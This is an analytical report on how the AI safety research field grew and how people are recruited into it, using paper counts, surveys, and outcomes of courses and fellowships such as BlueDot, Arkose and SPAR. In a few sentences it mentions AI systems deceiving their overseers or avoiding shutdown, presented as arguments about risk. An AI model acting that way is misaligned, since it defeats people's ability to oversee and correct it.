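A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts alone. Silva repeated the work on samples with a second model. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the first screening, but on only 85% when deciding whether safety was central to a paper or a side issue, which is moderate agreement at best after allowing for chance. One of the paper's two authors checked the 131 cases where the models disagreed and agreed with the original label in 96. Errors of this size could change the totals somewhat, but they could hardly produce an eightfold increase.

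The number of papers also doesn't equal the number of researchers, because a student may write one safety paper and return to other work, while a full-time researcher may contribute to five. Still, the paper count suggests that the headcount left out many people. If an accepted paper takes one person-year on average, the 1,282 papers of 2025 would have needed about twice the technical FTEs that the headcount found, not including research that never reached a conference.

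Public concern can't explain the field's growth on its own. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by a little over a third after ChatGPT, and if the same fraction of aware people went on to become researchers, a third more aware people would yield about a third more researchers. Concern about extinction fell while safety papers were increasing fastest. Awareness could have risen far more among people who already worked on machine learning, and they needed the least training to start writing safety papers. ChatGPT may have given them both a reason to worry and a new subject that reviewers and employers cared about.

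### Were there too few applicants?

Applications would show the effect of publicity more directly than papers. The available evidence on the field's fellowships in 2026 does not suggest a general lack of applicants. Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and a few receive thousands of applications for a single round. By one estimate from April 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows would finish such programmes that year. That is at least twice the number of people who, according to 80,000 Hours, work on alignment and control.

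These figures cover a single year, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular book, letter or television interview brought the applicants in. A programme could find out by publishing weekly application numbers and asking applicants where they first heard of it. The weekly numbers would show whether publicity only brought forward applications that would have come anyway, because the rise would then be followed by an equal drop below the usual level.

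Some fellowships also leave places unfilled even though they reject nearly all applicants. As with the posts that stay empty despite hundreds of applicants, publicity could still help if it reached people with the rare quality that selectors want. More of the same publicity would mostly add applicants like those these programmes already reject.

### Where awareness may still be scarce

The best case for raising awareness today concerns particular groups. Almost everyone in rich countries has heard from television or newspapers that some experts fear AI, but fewer people know why. A machine-learning professor may have seen the headlines about extinction and dismissed them without reading the technical work on how a system trained to seek approval could learn to deceive its overseers. In a poll of the general public, she would count as aware. The YouGov survey of late 2024 suggests, weakly,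 that knowledge matters. In that survey, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents, though people who were already worried may read more about AI.

Persuading such a professor could matter more than persuading many students. The 2025 headcount includes 13 university groups each named after a single academic, and together they have about 100 FTEs, or nearly eight per group. A professor who turns to safety brings students, a budget and the ability to supervise. Approaching senior researchers directly, unlike general publicity, could show whether they stay away because they don't know the argument or because they know it and have better options.

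Officials are another such group, and the case that awareness mattered is strong here. In the 2025 lists, Britain's AI Security Institute has about 75 technical and non-technical FTEs, the European AI Office has 50 and the American government's counterpart to the British institute has 10. All three date from 2023 or 2024. Ministers were unlikely to fund bodies to study a risk they had never heard of, so awareness probably increased the number of posts, much as Musk's donation had in 2015. The European office is the weakest example, because the European Union was already preparing its law on AI before ChatGPT and would have needed people to apply it.

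This effect makes the years after 2022 hard to interpret. If the number of researchers rose because worried governments and donors created jobs, then awareness started the growth, and a lack of jobs had held it back until then. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different advice. The first favours briefing officials and donors, while the second implies that a campaign aimed at students would only have added applicants for the same jobs.

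Nearly all the polling and most of the organisations in the headcount come from the United States and Britain, so other countries are harder to judge. Critics of the count pointed out that it had missed Chinese institutes that describe their work as AI safety. A short list of Chinese groups may therefore mean that few Chinese researchers have taken up the subject, or only that searches in English miss them.

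### Publicity and the race to build AI

Critics have long objected that publicity about AI risk also attracts people to the work that safety researchers worry about. Explaining why advanced AI might be dangerous involves explaining how powerful it might be, and some listeners will remember only that it might be powerful. Others accept the warning and conclude that they should build the technology before someone less careful does. Silva, drawing on the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, argues that the prospect of catastrophe has spurred some believers to try to develop advanced AI first. The effect is hard to assess. Anthropic, for example, had more technical safety FTEs in 2025 than any other company in the headcount, but it also builds some of the most capable models.

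AI companies have grown faster than safety organisations. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025. A reader of the headcount estimated that research on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year, against 21% for technical safety research. With capabilities research growing at 35%, the ratio of safety to capabilities research would fall by more than a quarter in three years.

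By contrast, the safety share of accepted conference papers rose from 1.5% to 6.4% between 2023 and 2025. Even so, safety papers made up only about 12% of the growth in accepted papers over those two years. Conference papers probably understate the growth of capabilities work, because companies are publishing less of what they know about building stronger models. Safety and capabilities work are also hard to separate, because a better method of alignment training also makes a chatbot more useful to paying customers.

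This growth doesn't show how much the warnings contributed to it. ChatGPT drew investors and engineers to AI far more effectively than any essay on extinction could, and most of the people who joined AI companies after 2022 would probably have done so if nobody had mentioned the risk. The objection that warnings encourage people to build AI is stronger for the years before ChatGPT, when few people took advanced AI seriously and a book or a conference could introduce a future founder to the idea. People who read a warning published in 2026 have already heard that AI is powerful and lucrative, so it is less likely to lead them to start companies, and also less likely to surprise potential safety researchers.

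## Recruiting experienced researchers and professionals

Machine-learning professors, like everyone else, encounter general publicity about AI safety through headlines or podcasts. A few people have instead approached such researchers individually, explained the argument in full and asked what they thought of it.

In February and March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. All but five had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Most were early in their careers. Their median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students and three were full professors. The invitation offered payment for a conversation about the future of AI and did not mention safety, so it did not appeal only to people who already cared about safety. But very few people replied, and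 Gates thought this had skewed the sample towards friendly people.

### Agreement without a change of work

Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, which is also dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. Of the 91 who responded to the second, 55 called it valid at some point.

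People who accepted the argument were barely more interested in working on the problem than people who rejected it. Gates got some answer from 55 people about whether they would do alignment research. Thirteen were interested but had reservations, three already did such research, and most of the rest said no. Of the 50 who had also given a view on the first argument, 68% of those who accepted it and 69% of those who rejected it were uninterested. The sceptics in this comparison were probably more open than most, because Gates tended not to ask unconvinced people this question, to avoid frustrating them.

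Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers again and 82 answered, according to Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. Forty-two said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 had taken new action in their work because of it. Nine of those 12 came from the 47 who had accepted the first argument, and three from the other 35. With so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

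Gates asked only for a yes or no, so a "new action" might be a new research project or an afternoon of reading. None of the 12 who said yes had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. Of the 13 who had, 11 answered the follow-up, and all said no. If interest made no difference, a result like this would still occur about 15% of the time, so it doesn't show that interested people are less likely to act. But it is a good reason not to count researchers as recruited just because they expressed interest in an interview.

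The reasons people gave are more useful than the totals. Almost all the interested researchers said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. The uninterested ones had other priorities and skills, thought the problem was somebody else's to solve, or wanted to see examples of it in existing systems. Gates suspected that people who were asked whether they would work on alignment took this to mean whether they had room for a project close to what they already did. Few researchers were considering the complete change of direction that a career in safety usually requires.

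Three-quarters of the 97 researchers had heard of AI safety before the interview, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. The term "AI safety" was better known in this group than the ideas behind it, and explaining those ideas persuaded about half. Those researchers still lacked a suitable problem and a reason to drop other work, so in this report's terms this was mostly a failure of recruitment. Researchers who wanted examples in existing systems might answer differently today, because the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released.

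### Choosing what researchers should read

For *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 randomly selected authors from leading conferences to rate texts and talks introducing AI safety on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were. They rated a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt highest. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, which people in effective altruism admired, got the lowest ratings. Respondents wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk.

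Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's series hardly mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked it because they had to accept so little to agree with it. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read the series and carry on as before, but would at least know the argument after Gates's own talk, which also scored well. Gates and Burns had not asked whether any of the material changed respondents' minds or their work. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have raised the talk's scores, although Gates found them quite willing to criticise.

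The test shows that the texts that drew the field's early members can put off the researchers it now wants, but not that a gentler text would recruit them. Another commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much of the preference was for respected colleagues. This would be worth doing, because if much of it was, the field could ask well-known researchers to make the full argument instead of diluting it.

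### Arkose

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered individual calls to mid-career machine-learning professionals, and then handed the leadership to Victoria Brook. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 people, nearly all of them only once, for an average of 37 minutes. The calls covered the risks, research directions related to the person's expertise, and specific jobs or sources of funding. Arkose could also introduce people to 41 experts who had agreed to advise them. It therefore offered much of what Gates's interviewees had said they lacked.

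Arkose found 179 of the 311 by emailing researchers whose papers had been accepted at conferences. It wrote to more than 40 people for each reply. By Arkose's own assessment, 46% of the people on these calls knew nothing about AI safety beforehand, and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Over a year and a half, then, about 80 published researchers heard the case for AI safety for the first time.

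Just over half of participants filled in a feedback form after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 126 people, or 41% of everyone Arkose called, treating non-respondents as a no. They were predicting their own behaviour minutes after a friendly conversation, and Gates's follow-up suggests discounting such predictions heavily. Arkose considered bringing forward a professor's involvement by one to three months a great outcome. If all 126 people gained that much, the total would be 10 to 30 years of earlier involvement, though this might mean only reading papers at weekends.

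When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications, it cited privacy and shared only a chart of what participants reported after six months. Privacy is a better reason to withhold names than totals, since a count of how many of the 311 had published a safety paper a year later would have identified nobody. Without such a count, or a comparison with researchers who got the same email and ignored it, we can't tell whether Arkose added any researchers to the field.

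Arkose closed in 2025 for lack of funding. It had asked for $200,000, which with its remaining money would have paid for another year and 300 to 800 calls. Several funders said it was close to their standard but gave little explanation for turning it down. Brook guessed that they feared clumsy outreach would put senior people off for good. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the calls failed. One extra professor a year moving her laboratory to safety research would probably have justified the budget, but nobody outside Arkose knows whether that happened.

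### Experienced people who apply without an invitation

Other professionals have come forward on their own. In interviews from 2026, 18 people with an average of about 15 years' experience in technology, law, government, consulting and similar fields described trying to enter AI safety, and seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners described the hiring side. At least three of the 18 had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the change. The interviewers were attempting the same move at their own expense. They found most of the 18 through responses to an article they had written about the difficulty of entering the field, so people who had got in easily had less reason to respond.

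Most of these jobs were in operations, communications, policy or management, so these accounts are little evidence of how hard it is for an experienced scientist to get a research post. They are still indirectly relevant to research. In an earlier round of interviews, employers described researchers who had become managers out of duty rather than because it suited them. Hiring a capable manager from outside could give those researchers more time for research and ease employers' shortage of supervisors.

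These professionals clearly already knew about AI safety. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), then a freelance web designer, traces her interest to a video that an algorithm recommended. Within about six months, she had taken a course, sought career advice twice, attended a conference, and redesigned websites for two safety organisations without pay. Everyone told her that the field needed her skills. Awareness and recruitment had both succeeded, since publicity had reached her and she had offered her work, but by June she had promising leads and no paid contract.

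The number of applicants explains some of these rejections. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked immediately ready for the next stage. If even half of those 20 could do the job, the employer would have to reject nine good people without any prejudice or error.

It is harder to explain why posts stay empty for months. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. A post filled this way is vacant for eight months even when everything goes well. Some interviewees also reported that employers openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. The apparent paradox may also come partly from combining different organisations'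 experiences, since nobody established that the employers with 20 promising candidates were the ones with long vacancies.

### Three explanations for the rejections

A year earlier, gergo (2025) had argued in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* that many strong applicants who fail have the skills but lack "context", meaning familiarity with the field's organisations, ideas, books and disputes, and some history of taking part in it. He described a professional who was puzzled when Open Philanthropy rejected them in the first round for a chief-of-staff post, but understood why after attending an effective altruism conference. On his account, newcomers can gain this context themselves by reading, volunteering and meeting people.

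However, the term covers at least three things. A candidate may not know the arguments, may not agree with them, or may not know people in the field. David Kristoffersson, who hired for a small AI safety group, replied to gergo that he didn't care about insiders' vocabulary but cared a great deal whether candidates took the risk seriously and had thought about how soon it might arrive. Reading helps candidates who have never met the arguments but may not help those who have considered them and disagree.

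Knowing people may matter more than either. gergo guessed that 30 to 50% of paid roles in the movement are filled without an open round, because managers ask their contacts for names or give paid work to a volunteer. Another commenter, Conor Barnes, put the figure above 80% for senior posts and around 20% for junior ones. If these impressions are roughly right, an experienced outsider who relies on advertisements never sees most of the jobs at her level. She may then apply for junior jobs and lose to younger people whom employers expect to be easier to guide.

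gergo also limited his argument in a way that weakens it as an explanation of the 2026 interviews. He thought context mattered most for strategy, theoretical safety research, fundraising and management, and less for operations, communications and empirical technical work such as interpretability. Several of the professionals interviewed in 2026 wanted exactly the operations and communications jobs for which he considered it less important. It also suggests that a good machine-learning engineer who applies for empirical safety research should have an easier time than they did.

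A rival explanation is that employers fail to recognise good experience gained elsewhere. In the 2026 interviews, three organisations admitted that they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described questions about candidates' values that instead tested familiarity with the community, for example by asking which events they had attended. One recruiter had to screen candidates for taste and judgement, though nobody had defined either. Several people told a former public-health official that government employees are too rigid for AI safety, although her work had largely involved improvising under uncertainty.

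Some employers have been pleased with outsiders they hired. In the earlier interviews, one organisation described a senior professional with no background in AI safety who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. Others thought most experienced people could do the same. A commenter who had run a small AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted this, unless the newcomer got far more individual mentoring than anyone was likely to provide. One successful hire doesn't settle the question, because employers describe their successes more readily than their failures.

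Or employers may be right to reject many of these candidates. One organisation found that people with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. Other employers said that many genuine applicants lacked the practical ability when tested, and that some couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés. Applicants can now use AI to match a résumé to a job description almost word for word, so a strong-looking application is weaker evidence of ability. This explanation is based on people's actual work, but the evidence comes from very few employers, and at least one work test appears to have measured different skills from those in the job description.

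Employers could fairly easily find out which explanation matters most. An organisation could give its work test to a random sample of the outsiders it rejected on their résumés, and have someone mark the results without knowing who wrote them. If the rejected people did as well as those who had advanced, the résumé screening would be discarding good candidates. If they did badly, the rejections would have been justified, provided the test is accurate.

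The organisation could isolate the effect of context by offering a randomly chosen half of its outside applicants a few weeks of paid preparation before the interviews. If the prepared applicants did much better than the rest, that would support gergo's view. If they still failed, and interviewers noted disagreement about the risk more often than ignorance of it, more courses would not help. Work tests can't fully show who suits a job, though. In Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round, managers needed about two months of working with people to see this, so the best evidence would be how outsiders and insiders perform a year after being hired.

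The current evidence most strongly supports a shortage of posts relative to applicants, followed by employers' trouble with unfamiliar credentials, which some employers admit. Lack of context probably matters for senior strategy jobs. There is almost no evidence either way for technical research, because almost none of these accounts come from scientists who tried to move into it.

### Routes into the field in mid-career

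The usual advice to newcomers is to do what Marais did: volunteer, take courses and write in public. This favors people who can afford months without income. Seven of the 18 professionals could no longer sustain the effort, and five had started building something of their own instead. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, told Marais that he too doubted the advice to write publicly. He would rather see candidates show success in the work they want to do, though he conceded that this is hard for generalist jobs.

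Short paid contracts would let them do that. Mark Aiken, a commenter on the same post, proposed that organisations hire outsiders for single tasks, such as a communications strategy or a review of legal templates. The organisation sees real work instead of a résumé, and gets something useful even if the two sides don't continue working together. A commenter on gergo's post made a similar suggestion, having introduced lobbyists with 20 to 40 years of experience to policy organisations for individual projects. The lobbyists could help without joining the community. This seems the best of the proposals for specialists, because it would produce evidence about all three explanations at little cost. It suits work that someone can hand over at the end of a month, but a month is too short to show the value of a research manager, which depends on knowing the staff and the projects.

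One interviewee thought the field could learn from the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States. It assessed graduates of any subject once, and any federal agency could then hire those who passed into two-year paid positions. A shared test could save a lot of effort. If 670 applicants each spend four hours on an application, they spend 2,680 hours in total, while an employer who gives each application five minutes spends 56 hours. But the fellowship served a single government, whereas AI safety organisations disagree about whether to look first for commitment to the mission or for professional competence. A shared test would help only if employers agreed to accept the results and there were funded places for the people who passed.

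Pairing newcomers with younger people who know the field, as gergo suggests, would be cheaper. The older partner would bring experience that funders trust, and the younger one would bring contacts. They could start new projects without waiting for an employer to create a vacancy, but two people who are each inexperienced in some way would have to judge whether a project is worth doing.

None of these routes fits the researchers whom Gates interviewed. They already had jobs and laboratories, and those who were interested wanted a defined problem near their own work. A grant for one such project, with an established safety researcher as co-author, would require much less of them than a new career. Similarly, Arkose found it useful to discuss with professors open funds relevant to their work and to stress that safety research can appear at leading conferences. The risk is that academics would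 describe their existing research in the language of safety and carry on, as Open Philanthropy worried after the 2015 grants. Requiring a co-author from the field would make that harder, but it would take up some of the senior researchers' time that employers already lack.

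## BlueDot's 2022 course: from interest to full-time work

Unlike the machine-learning researchers whom Gates interviewed, some people had asked to hear about AI safety, but until 2021 the field had little to offer them. In *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (2024), Jamie Bernardi recalls a Cambridge reading group he ran on technical safety papers. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, while the regulars kept having to explain the same basics. The usual advice to beginners was to read an entire web forum or ask a researcher for a conversation.

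Dewi Erwan, who worked with the city's effective altruism group, and Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student, designed a course to prepare people for the reading group. They tested it on a few organisers of similar groups in early 2021 and opened it to everyone online that summer. Erwan expected about 50 applications and got about 260. Lockdowns may have increased the number, but hundreds of people evidently knew enough about AI safety to want a course before ChatGPT made the subject famous.

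The next round, whose participants the organisers later traced, began in January 2022. Erwan and Bernardi ran it, and that August their project became BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that still teaches AI safety.

### Readings, discussions and a light selection

Participants spent about five hours a week for eight weeks on set readings and a discussion in a small online group led by a facilitator, and then did a short project. Cambridge EA's *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals* offered facilitators £800 for about four hours' work a week. They had to know at least half of the readings and be able to summarise them, but didn't need to have led a group before.

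Facilitating a discussion is much easier than mentoring. Nobody supervised a research project from week to week, and the course was too short to teach machine learning. Bernardi acknowledged that students who lacked the necessary skills would not gain them from the course. It could help people decide whether to seek work in the field and where to apply, but they had to learn to do research elsewhere.

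Facilitators were hard to find in 2022. The organisers sent last-minute messages to people they knew, and BlueDot later called the shortage a significant barrier to growth. It solved the problem by hiring teaching fellows, who work at least half-time and lead five to ten courses each. BlueDot could therefore buy more teaching capacity fairly quickly, but the employers MATS Research interviewed doubted that money could expand research supervision in the same way.

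Anyone could apply, though Ngo wrote in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* that he expected the course to be most useful to people with technical backgrounds. Applicants sent a CV or LinkedIn profile and described their experience of AI safety and their career plans. Two staff members spent two weeks on the 450 applications and offered places to 342 people, about three in four. Most of the selection therefore happened before anyone read an application, when people decided whether to spend eight weeks on AI safety.

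### The follow-up in 2024

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares what these people were doing when they applied with what they were doing about two years later. From the application forms, BlueDot judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) already worked on AI safety. In January 2024 it surveyed the alumni, and it also searched their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blogs for signs of work motivated by AI safety. It concluded that 123 now did such work roughly full-time. (BlueDot gives this as 37%, but 123 of 342 is 36%.)

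The difference is 105 people. Of these, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan.

Several things could have made the count too high. The people who judged the outcomes had run the course and were looking for its effects. They also knew far more about the alumni in 2024 than about the applicants in 2022, so they could have mistaken someone who had already started safety work, but barely mentioned it on the form, for a newcomer. "AI safety-motivated work" is also a broad category. BlueDot did not say how many of the 123 were researchers, and the rest may have organised events or managed offices. It first described the 37% as having an impact, then changed this to working on AI safety after a reader objected that the two are different.

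The count could also be too low, because alumni who had no public profile and didn't answer the survey would probably not have been counted as working on AI safety, even if they were. BlueDot didn't publish how many people answered, so we can't tell how often this happened.

The figure of 342 counts everyone who was offered a place, and BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended. In the summer of 2021, about 71% of participants came to at least three-quarters of the discussions. At that rate, about 240 people would have taken most of the 2022 course. If all 123 were among them, about half of the people who took most of the course ended up in AI safety. But some of the 123 may have dropped out after a week or two, and the course can hardly have helped them much.

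The field's headcounts offer a rough check. They rose by about 700 full-time equivalents between 2022 and 2025, so 105 people would be about 15% of that growth. That is a lot for one eight-week course, especially as BlueDot counted its alumni well before the end of that period. Either the course was one of the main ways into the field, or BlueDot counted kinds of work that the headcounts left out, or both.

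### How many people the course added

Bernardi himself doubted that such figures could show what a course had caused. He wrote that people take a course because they are already interested in its subject, so "you'll never know the counterfactual of which steps they took because of your course". He was writing about courses in general, but the objection applies to the 85 who already wanted the career. Most participants had read a book or several blog posts about AI safety before they applied.

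BlueDot partly accepted this. It said the course had helped the 85 find good jobs sooner and do them better, and claimed to have changed the careers of only the 20. In the body of the post, BlueDot says that "most of the 20" would not otherwise have been working in AI safety, but in the conclusion it says this of all 20.

We can calculate the course's effect if we assume how many people in each group would have stayed out of the field without it. The course cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total.

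| Of the 85 with plans, how many needed the course | Of the 20 without plans | People added | Share of 342 | Cost per person added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 3% | £13,700 |
| None | 20 | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |
| 17 (one in five) | 15 | 32 | 9% | £4,700 |
| 34 (two in five) | 20 | 54 | 16% | £2,800 |
| 85 | 20 | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |

None of these results is a measured effect. The last row is hard to believe, since it assumes that nobody with a plan would have carried it out without the course. But the true effect could also be lower than the first row. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the course ended, and by January 2024 there were more jobs in AI safety and far more reasons to think about it. Someone who had no career plan in early 2022 but was curious enough to apply for the course might well have entered the field because of these changes, even without taking the course.

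The 85 would be easier to interpret if BlueDot had reported how many of the 342 wanted a career in AI safety when they applied. Suppose 240 of the 324 who were not yet in the field had wanted one. Then 35% of those 240 entered the field, compared with 24% of the others, and it would be wrong to treat the 85 as bound to succeed. If only 120 had wanted one, 71% of them entered the field, compared with 10% of the others, and they would look much more like people who would have done so without the course. BlueDot could work out the actual number from its application forms.

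The summer 2021 round gives another rough estimate. After the course, the organisers asked participants how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and how likely they had been before it. The average rise was 10%. If this means ten percentage points, the same rise among 342 people would add about 34 careers. But only 83 of the 168 participants answered, and if the others became no more likely to pursue such a career, the figure would be about 17. Both figures rely on people's guesses about their own futures, so the agreement with the middle of the table may be a coincidence.

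Helping people start sooner also has value. If the course brought each of the 85 forward by six months, it produced about 42 extra years of work, roughly what 20 additional people would do in two years. But starting people sooner doesn't raise the 2024 count if they would have arrived by the end of 2023 anyway. And if the number of jobs was fixed, the course could have changed 20 careers without adding 20 people to the field.

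Early critics of the course thought that anyone serious could already learn the subject from the original essays. Bernardi agreed that people willing to do that were likely to become successful researchers, and that there was little point in teaching many people when they had few places to go next. But he replied that a syllabus saves even the best people a great deal of time. If he is right, the course probably most affected the careers of people who would not have persevered alone, and they may not be the ones most likely to become independent researchers.

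He is too pessimistic in saying "never". BlueDot turned down 108 applicants and could have searched for them online in the same way, although neither BlueDot nor the other large programmes have published such a comparison.

### From 342 places to 10,000 alumni

BlueDot Impact trained 800 people in 2023, and its *Case for support 2024 2026* set targets of about 3,000 for 2024 and 5,000 for 2025. According to its *About us*, it trained 3,500 in 2024 and has now trained over 10,000 in all, including people on its biosecurity courses. It has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year. A recruiter's advert, Jack and Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, mentions a goal of more than 10,000 participants a year, about thirty times the number in the 2022 round.

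BlueDot's claims about its results have become vaguer. It says that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role or say who counts as a graduate. In a 2025 job advert, it said that about 1,000 of its 5,000 alumni (20%) were in "high-impact jobs". But the courses also attract government officials and staff of AI companies, some of whom must have had those jobs when they enrolled. In the same advert, BlueDot said it planned to place 1,000 people in such roles during 2025. Its timeline for that year lists monthly courses and new funding but no placements.

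BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* says that "100s" of the 10,000 now work on making AI go well, far fewer than the 2,500 that 25% would imply. Counting only people who finish still leaves a gap. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) found that half of participants completed a project. If only they count as graduates, and if other courses are similar, 25% of graduates is still 1,250 people. The 25% might describe only recent courses or include jobs outside AI safety. It can't be compared with the 36% from 2022, for which BlueDot at least explained how it had searched.

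### Bootcamps and student groups

ML4Good runs eight-day residential camps, each for about 20 people who want to start a career in AI safety or move into it. Participants prepare for 10 to 20 hours beforehand and agree to answer surveys afterwards, so ML4Good should be able to trace them more completely than BlueDot could trace its 2022 participants. But its call for the spring 2026 camps lists only where alumni have gone, not how many went to each place. The list includes Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Commission, but also the MATS fellowship, which is further training rather than a job.

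Student groups reach people earlier still. Open Philanthropy used to pay the organisers of most university AI safety groups, then handed this work to Kairos, a non-profit founded in 2024. Kairos gives organisers money and advice from a more experienced organiser. In autumn 2025, it supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. It has since passed 100 per semester, up from 15 at the start. Coefficient Giving has granted it $50 million for two years.

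Kairos has identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It had an AI agent search for past participants, then checked each case by hand, using what it calls a relatively high bar for which employers count. Kairos doesn't break down the total by programme, so we don't know how many came from student groups and how many from SPAR, its much larger research programme. The two together had 374 participants in autumn 2025 alone. The share who had found such jobs across all rounds must therefore be well below BlueDot's 36%, though many participants had finished only recently and Kairos used a stricter definition.

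Kairos believes it is mainly responsible for many of these careers, because many of the 80 had been in no other programme and because surveys before and after its programmes also suggest this. The first reason is weak, since a student who joins one programme and then gets a job may have been able to get the job without it.

Kairos also reports that its most promising participants now begin to have an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it used to expect. It attributes this to urgency, with people dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. That would make recruitment faster, but a student who leaves university early still has to learn to do research. The estimate also covers only the participants Kairos had judged most promising.

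### Could the 2022 rate hold?

The share of BlueDot alumni who work full-time on AI safety almost certainly fell after the 2022 course. If 36% of all 10,000 alumni did so, that would be 3,600 people, more than three times the field's headcount in 2025. The headcounts miss some people, and some alumni studied biosecurity, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference.

A fall was to be expected even if the teaching improved, as BlueDot says it did. The 2022 course drew on people who had been interested for years but had no course to take, and later courses could not draw on that backlog again. The later courses are also shorter and broader. BlueDot Impact recommends starting with a 25-hour course on AI strategy, which is open to people of all backgrounds and which some take in five days. Selection may also have become more hurried. In 2022, two people each read about 22 applications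 per working day, while the recruiter job is advertised for someone who can clear more than 100.

The number of people a course adds matters more to the supply of researchers than the share of participants whose careers it changes. If the 2022 course added 20 people, courses for 10,000 would add as many by changing the career of one participant in 500. If they changed the career of one in 100, they would add 100 people. If a place costs £550, as BlueDot expected for 2024, each person added would cost £55,000. That is seven times the cost in the second row of the table, but less than many researchers earn in a year.

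BlueDot now also offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which let people leave their jobs and work their way into the field. The grants remove a financial obstacle that reading and discussion could not. They also make future results harder to compare with those of 2022, because a person living on a grant could count as working full-time on AI safety before any employer has hired them.

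## AI Safety Camp and SPAR: research with light supervision

A research project, unlike a BlueDot discussion group, needs someone who can choose a question and notice when the work is going wrong. Two part-time programmes, AI Safety Camp and SPAR, often give that job to people with only a few years' more experience than the participants. If those participants go on to do useful research, the field may need less of its senior researchers' time for supervision than employers think.

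### How the programmes divide the work

AI Safety Camp runs for about three months a year and has been online since the pandemic. Under its rules for 2026, a project lead proposes a project, revises the plan with an organiser's help and then chooses a team. Someone can lead a research project after one year of a doctorate, a research internship at a safety organisation or an earlier training programme. Leads must work on the project for at least 10 hours a week. In 2024, the camp asked team members for at least five hours a week and had 130 participants on 26 projects, an average of five per project. The organisers have sometimes paid stipends of $1,000 to $1,500, but had no money for them when they invited leads for 2026.

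The organisers used to assess team applicants themselves. This was the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and they often couldn't tell whether someone suited a particular project. Project leads now interview their own applicants. AI Safety Camp argues that it doesn't compete with other programmes for mentors, because it looks for thoughtful leads who might become well-known researchers later. This is mostly right, since few second-year doctoral students would otherwise be supervising anyone.

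SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, has stricter requirements for supervisors. Its mentors usually have at least the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, and less senior mentors must propose projects close to their existing work. According to SPAR, a mentor proposes a project, chooses the participants and supervises them for 2 to 10 hours a week. Participants work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, and SPAR accepts people who have never done research. An older version of SPAR's website told participants to expect no pay, though projects can now apply for up to $30,000 for computing and other research costs.

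In autumn 2025, SPAR had 80 projects and 309 participants, nearly four per project. If each project had one mentor, each participant got 0.5 to 2.5 hours of the mentor's time a week, or roughly 7 to 34 hours over the programme. By comparison, MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows.

The camp and SPAR therefore have about the same number of newcomers per supervisor, and differ mainly in the supervisors' experience. Tristan Williams led a project at the camp, which had judged him largely on his idea, and thought he had probably been too inexperienced to lead one at SPAR.

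### What a new researcher costs

AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research to survey and interview its alumni. Arb was not independent of the camp, since two of its founders had attended and AI Safety Camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of conversations there. When the camp was close to shutting down for lack of money, AI Safety Camp told potential donors that, by Arb's preliminary estimate, each new researcher cost $12,000 to $30,000.

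AI Safety Camp said in early 2025 that its alumni had gone on to 43 jobs in AI safety. Its itemised list contains 29 jobs and at least 16 founders, so the 43 must include some of the founders. Many of the positions are at research organisations such as Redwood Research and Google DeepMind, while others are in campaigning or training newcomers. The nine editions completed by then had offered about 380 places, so 43 positions would be about 11% of that number. This share may be too low, because the camp counted only the positions it knew of and left out doctoral students and independent researchers. It may also be too high as a measure of how many became researchers, because it includes campaigners and one person can hold two positions.

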